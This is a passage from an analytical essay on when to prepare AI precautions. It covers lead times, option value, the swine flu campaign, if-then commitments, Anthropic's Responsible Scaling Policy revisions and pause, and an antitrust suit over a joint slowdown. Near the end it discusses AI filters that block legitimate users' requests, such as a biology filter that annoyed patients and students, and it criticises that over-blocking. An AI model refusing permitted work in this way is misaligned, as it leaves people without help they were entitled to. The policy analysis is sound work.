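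Lead times also add up when one step depends on another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem with OpenAI's proposed federal framework for regulating AI. The framework's most important duties, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, need methods that nobody has developed yet. If developing a method took two years and an 18-month wait followed, the whole process would take three and a half years.

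Writing a bill is quick by comparison. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, another bill on advanced AI, in July 2026, seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft. More than four months later, it was still not law, and one of its sponsors had revised it.

The draft SAFE AI Act partly allows for the time needed to develop tests and standards by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, since that power takes the least time to set up. But until the tests and standards existed, the secretary would have to rely on whatever evidence was available, much as officials did when they acted on Amazon's warning about Fable 5.

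Planned lead times are often too short. The European standards bodies, for example, took longer than the roughly two years planned. People who are unsure how long a preparation will take can still use the first rule by estimating the chance that the danger will arrive before the work is done, and starting when that chance reaches *c* / (*c* + *k*). Overruns raise that chance, so a project prone to them needs an earlier start.

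### The value of waiting

The rules so far treat the forecast as fixed. But people learn over time, and sometimes they would choose better by waiting. Economists have studied this since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered irreversible damage to nature.

Fisher (1997) restates their model in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can develop a piece of land now or later, cannot undo the development, and will learn before the second decision how much the land is worth developed and how much it is worth wild. Suppose that damming a valley now would bring in $5 million more than leaving it wild in the first period. In the second period, the dam is equally likely to be worth $40 million more than the wild valley or $30 million less. The second-period average is $5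 million more, so building now is worth an average of $10 million more over the two periods than leaving the valley wild.

A planner who waits can build if the news is good and leave the valley alone if it is bad, so waiting is worth half of $40 million, or $20 million. A planner who forgets that information is coming will value waiting at only $5 million, the average gain from building later, and will build now. The $15 million difference is the option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the planner in this example cares only about averages.

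Publishing a model's weights, like building the dam, is hard to undo, whereas a developer that offers the model from its own servers can still publish the weights later. The argument therefore supports a period of hosted access before an open-weight release.

But Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting assumes that the information will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land, as Fisher and Hanemann point out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). If people can learn about something only by trying it, waiting teaches them nothing. Anthropic learned how badly its biology filter annoyed patients and students partly because they used Fable 5 and complained. This is the best argument for releasing a system to a limited group, which lets people learn from its use while the developer can still reverse the decision.

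Waiting for more information also helps only if the information arrives in time to act on it. Ord thinks it is very unlikely that anyone will know when transformative AI is coming until it is nearly here, and he thinks only the crudest responses will be possible by then. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median was still 2038 but that he could not rule out the next nine months. People who wait may learn more about which safeguards work than about when they will need them.

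### Precautions that people cannot undo

Precautions can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, studies pollution policies that force firms to spend money they can't get back, such as on equipment that cleans power station smoke. Unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait for more information, even though the risk of permanent damage is a reason to act now.

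In his models, the second reason grows stronger as uncertainty increases. In one example, factories add 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that never disappears, and a policy to end these emissions would cost $4 billion. The government should act immediately if the amount of pollution changes predictably, but wait until 6.74 million tons have built up if the amount also fluctuates at random by about a million tons a year. If the fluctuations are four times as large, it should wait until there are 16.21 million tons.

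This seems to contradict the usual case for precaution, in which uncertainty about permanent damage is a reason to act. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits people to its whole future cost, while waiting a little longer adds only a little pollution. He admits that it may be extreme to assume that none of the cost is recoverable.

Pindyck's result applies best to laws that require firms to spend heavily on specialised equipment or procedures to guard against harms that grow slowly, as discrimination by hiring software might. Waiting a little longer then does only a little harm. The result applies less well to filters, because they are easy to loosen and adopting one therefore commits a company to very little. It also applies less well if a stolen model could cause a catastrophe at any time. A short wait then carries a small chance of an enormous loss, and the hazard-rate rule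 is the better guide.

### Adopting a technology slowly

Adopting a technology more slowly can also be a precaution. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster will happen, and each year without one makes it less likely.

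In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and each would suffer yearly damage of one to five times its output. If the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the best plan takes about 40 years to spread it to every industry, slowly at first and then faster.

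It takes so long partly because years without a disaster are weak evidence. Under the model's rule for updating beliefs, the 20% probability is still about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40.

If the new technology grows faster, at 3.8% a year, the best plan takes almost 60 years. Faster growth makes a short delay less important compared with the enormous later benefits, and it makes the technology more damaging if people misuse it. Acemoglu and Lensman specify in the 2024 published version that this result holds only if the possible damage is large.

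The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, not a timetable. The model measures benefits as output, so it doesn't account for Bostrom's objection that people who die during a delay never receive those benefits. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, and that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse. They call the uncertainty about the model's main numbers huge.

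Their policy proposal depends less on those numbers. A government could let low-risk industries adopt the technology freely and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. They prove that, under their assumptions, some version of this policy is always better than leaving firms alone, because firms ignore part of the harm they might do to others. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 was similar, with most subjects open and biology closed.

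### Preparation that goes out of date

People who prepare early have to guess what the danger will look like. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) warns that AI will probably change many parts of life before it brings the biggest challenges. A plan designed for today's companies, laws and technology could be useless by then.

Ord writes that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the main AI companies and methods will be much the same as now. If it arrives in 2035, the leading companies may have failed, China may have built a strong chip industry of its own, and high unemployment may have made the public willing to accept much stricter rules. Nine years before he wrote, nobody had invented the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based.

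The first rule can account for obsolescence as part of *c*. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to build, each year it is ready early costs $1 million in interest and upkeep, and each year it is late costs $9 million. Under the rule, it should be ready in about 2029. Now suppose the safeguard also has a 20% chance each year of becoming obsolete and needing to be rebuilt. That adds an average of $2 million a year to *c*, bringing it to $3 million. The target probability then rises from 10% to 25%, which Ord's forecast reaches in about 2032.

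By the same calculation, preparations are worth more if they stay useful when the technology changes. The EU's computation threshold began to go out of date within a few years. A team that knows how to test models can design new tests for new models, so less of the money spent on the team is wasted.

Earlier AI could also shorten lead times by doing some of the preparation. If AI could write and check a technical standard in six months instead of three years, people could start later and still be ready on time. But this works only if helpful systems arrive well before dangerous ones.

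There is also a reason to start some work sooner than the rules suggest. Ord expects many more people to work on AI safety and governance as the danger gets closer, so one more person or grant probably achieves more now than it will later. He thinks this can matter more than the chance that the work will be finished too late. Yet he suspects that people already in the field neglect projects that take five years or more. If such a project looked like someone's best option before they considered AI's timing, he guesses it would still be the best about half the time.

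## Preparation that restricts no one, and how it becomes costly

Under the timing rules, a precaution that costs little each year should be ready long before an expensive one. Many precautions have a cheap part that people can often start years before they have to decide about the expensive part. For example, a government can learn to test AI models without banning any of them, and a company can build a filter without switching it on.

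### Making a vaccine and giving it

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 went wrong partly because officials made two decisions at once, to produce a vaccine and to give it to people. They feared that the virus that had infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, would return in the autumn as a deadly epidemic. Manufacturers needed months to make enough vaccine for the country, so officials had to order it in the spring, but they could have waited until it existed to decide whether to inject people. Instead, on March 24 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population and asked Congress for $135 million.

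When the injections began on October 1, no epidemic had appeared anywhere, even though the Southern Hemisphere had just had its winter flu season. Officials suspended the campaign in December because some people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Epidemiologists later estimated that the vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 among the 40 million.

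Those cases came from giving the vaccine, not from making it. In their review of the campaign for the government, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start and for not preparing to reconsider. The main drawback of a stockpile was the wait for doses. Officials could have shortened it by sending the vaccine to clinics in advance and agreeing which signs of an outbreak would start the injections.

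### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a similar separation for AI. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, which Winter directs. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now, while quickly building the ability to regulate it well later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years. They define this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
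- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to get their benefits and limit their risks.
- A dual-use technology this important to national security will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build that capacity, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock's preview of the essay included a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published argument doesn't depend on it, so people who expect the risks to be greater can accept the argument too.

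Europe's experience with the AI Act, whose standards are still unfinished after more than three years, is good evidence for the fourth assumption. The first assumption is more disputed, but Ord forecasts a slightly less than even chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.

| Measure | What it would involve | Cost or drawback that Winter and Bullock acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers privately send the government safety test results and details of their security | A burden if the rules demand too much |
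| Transparency | Developers publish their safety plans | Could expose trade secrets |
| Audits | Outsiders check whether a developer's plan is adequate and whether it follows the plan | Heavier than reporting, but still "fairly minimal" |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report serious dangers without losing their jobs | Some frivolous lawsuits, and leaks of trade secrets if the law is too broad |
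| Testing and hiring | Governments pay for model testing and recruit experts | Public money |
| Rules that an agency can update | Officials, not legislators, define which models a law covers | Less democratic control |

Whistleblower protection shows how such a measure might help. California's SB 53 protects only certain employees who work on catastrophic risks. A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report a serious danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who reported such a plan might have needed the Grassley bill's protection.

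They also oppose decisions that stop governments from regulating later. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress rarely passes laws, so if the ban had passed, the country might have spent years with no state AI rules and no federal ones to replace them.

### How small the burden would be

Winter and Bullock argue that their measures would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

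That estimate leaves out the work of producing what goes into the email, such as safety test results, but the extra work would be small for a company that already runs those tests. When the government asked for comments, none of the AI companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea, which is better evidence for the claim, though OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to what they would report and how often.

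Europe's requirement that staff understand AI proved expensive because it applied to very many organisations and didn't make clear what they had to do. A reporting rule can avoid both problems by covering a handful of large developers and listing exactly what they must send. Audits are harder to keep cheap, because an auditor needs access to secret information and has to judge whether a safety plan is good enough.

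The larger cost falls on taxpayers. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on this kind of preparation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over. For a $1 billion measure, that would be true only if success were worth $20 trillion. Preventing a catastrophe might be worth that much, but a slightly better reporting office would not be. The measure would break even if success were worth $20 billion, which is more plausible and supports spending generously but not without limit.

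More funding also doesn't let governments hire AI experts quickly. According to Bullock (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, but private companies can still pay AI researchers far more than any government does.

### If-then commitments

A rule that takes effect only at a set trigger, like the policy behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards, can be ready years before it costs much. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators use such if-then commitments. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year, and the danger it addresses has a 40% chance of arriving in the next ten years, with each year equally likely. Using the safeguard for all ten years costs $500 million. With a trigger, the developer pays nothing if the danger doesn't arrive and pays for five years on average if it does, so the expected cost is $100 million.

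This works only if people recognise the trigger in time. If the safeguard takes a year to build, the trigger has to come a year before the danger, which raises the expected cost to about $120 million. Testers then have to spot a model that is becoming dangerous, which is harder than spotting one that already is.

Anthropic based its Responsible Scaling Policy on commitments of this kind in 2023 and found the triggers difficult to define. At first it wanted its tests to leave a sixfold margin between current models and a dangerous level of ability. It dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because nobody could confidently say how large it should be. In the same revision, it stopped treating an early threshold for autonomous behaviour as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company no longer thought models at that level needed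 those safeguards, so the original rule would have imposed them unnecessarily.

By February 2026 the company faced what Anthropic (2026) calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials gave better evidence but took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

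In practice, Anthropic began adopting the safeguards when it lacked evidence of safety, instead of waiting for evidence of danger. This meant adopting them earlier, which made them more burdensome. The company judged that its stronger protections had come at "reasonable costs" to its operations. That judgement does not account for the burden on users whose legitimate requests the filters blocked.

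### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The 2023 policy also contained a much more expensive commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, describes Anthropic's promise to pause developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of ability. On February 24, 2026 Anthropic replaced it with promises that depend on its competitors. The new policy commits the company to delay in two situations:

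- If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

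Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when a pause would cost Anthropic most.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and away from safety rules. And a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers.

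The policy also says that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is a sound argument against an unconditional pause. But Anthropic recognised in 2023 that one company might not manage the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. An if-then commitment is easy to make because its burden comes later, so the company also has a reason to rewrite it as that burden gets closer.

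Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic responding to the post recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI company worthless.

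Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when neither promise applies. That wording leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

This discretion was tested in November. One of the policy's triggers is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, a definition Anthropic had revised in April and July because it was hard to apply. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said on November 10 that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model alone did not meet the threshold. For this stage, the February policy had planned security research, fuller records of AI development, more testing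 and an outside review, but not an automatic pause.

On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the pause was meant to let safety and security keep up. The pause is due to last six weeks, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei warning that it could continue if progress is unsatisfactory by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

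A developer can therefore pause without a binding promise. This pause is much narrower than the one Anthropic promised in 2023, since it postpones a release without stopping development. But it has a date for reconsidering, which the swine flu campaign lacked.

### The legal risk of slowing down together

If pausing alone achieves little, developers could slow down together. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging them to do so, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California.

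The plaintiffs suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google claim that the companies made an illegal agreement with each other, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

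The plaintiffs, who think a joint pause is illegal, will have to show that public statements of support amount to an agreement. Even if they fail, the companies will have to pay lawyers, and executives may become more reluctant to discuss safety with competitors. Anthropic, which thinks a lone pause could make the world less safe, has to account for both effects in its argument for joint action.

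Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. In April, Winter and Bullock had already suggested official guidance, or a legal exemption, for companies that share specified kinds of safety information. Such guidance restricts nobody and would have been more useful before the lawsuit than after it. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for an exemption.

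### How cheap preparation becomes expensive

A libertarian might object to this preparation, arguing that officials with the power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators hammers and watching them "hallucinate nails". They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that most of the measures they propose only gather information. Bullock admits that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new powers. One reader of his article replied that a Supreme Court ruling in June had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates technology companies, making it very difficult to build an expert staff there.

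The order against Claude Fable 5 is evidence for both sides. It shows that officials will use a power they have. But they used an old export-control rule, so keeping the government unprepared did not protect anyone. Better-prepared testers might also have helped the government end the shutdown sooner.

Preparation can also grow more expensive in small steps, none of which looks like a decision to restrict anyone. Outsiders can test for each step, and legislators or companies can write in a remedy for each at the beginning.

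| Step | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting turns into approval | Can a developer release its model if the agency never replies? | A deadline for the reply, published criteria and a right of appeal |
| A threshold goes unrevised | Are the models it covers still among the most capable? | A scheduled review by an agency that can change it |
| A temporary power stays | Does it end if nobody acts? | An expiry date |
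| Routine reports tie up scarce experts | Do they still have time to improve their tests? | Longer intervals between reports |
| Users lose access | What share of legitimate requests does the filter block in each field? | Published false-positive rates and a quick appeal |

The first step can happen without a new law, as when the order against Fable 5 gave developers reason to treat voluntary government previews as compulsory. Official guidance can also expand reporting duties. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Commission interprets this to include serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but it will base its enforcement on them. That interpretation is sensible after the Hugging Face attack, though it widens the duty without a vote.

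When criteria are published, a company at least knows what to do, as OpenAI did when Italy published its criteria. Publishing them may not shorten a shutdown, since Fable 5 had no published criteria to meet and came back sooner than ChatGPT did.

Thresholds can become outdated quickly. Winter and Bullock point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model a few months after the veto of California's SB 1047, which had a $100 million cost threshold. The final training run for the model's base apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the law would probably still not have covered the model. Winter and Bullock recommend letting an agency update such definitions. The European Commission can already update its computation threshold but had not done so by April 2026, so a law should also set a date for the review.

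Regular review can remove a needless burden, as when Anthropic downgraded the autonomy threshold. But Anthropic's freedom to revise its own policy also let it drop the promise to pause. A review is more trustworthy when someone other than the company bearing the burden has to approve the change.

Jack Clark warns that governments rarely give back powers. Expiry dates, the usual remedy, force legislators to vote again but don't guarantee that a power will end. In 2001, Congress put expiry dates on 16 sections of the Patriot Act that expanded surveillance, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date probably works better if legislators also require evidence before renewing, such as a count of how often officials used the power and what they found. Winter and Bullock avoid part of the problem by leaving broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the US government's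 dispute with Anthropic over a defence contract, in which they think officials misused powers meant for emergencies.

Demands on experts' time are easy to overlook because they don't appear as a separate expense. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. Frequent testing left its staff too little time to improve the tests, and in 2024 the company changed the interval to six months. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that one round finished three days late and that the extra time improved the results. This is slight evidence for a longer interval, but it comes from people who had tried both. The EU's small evaluation unit could face the same problem, because every routine report it must read leaves less time for testing models.

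Deadlines can be useful even when nobody enforces them. Anthropic now publishes safety goals with deadlines and grades itself on them. One goal was to build a system for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The company had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, so this success doesn't show that it would meet a deadline for a precaution that drove customers away.

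Users usually don't notice these preparations until a filter built as a reserve starts blocking their work. Their complaints can lead to large improvements, at least for the general public, as they did when Anthropic corrected its biology filter. An average false-positive rate doesn't show how much more often a filter blocks some specialists, so developers should publish the rate for each field. They should also decide appeals quickly enough to help a user in an emergency, as Hugging Face was in July.
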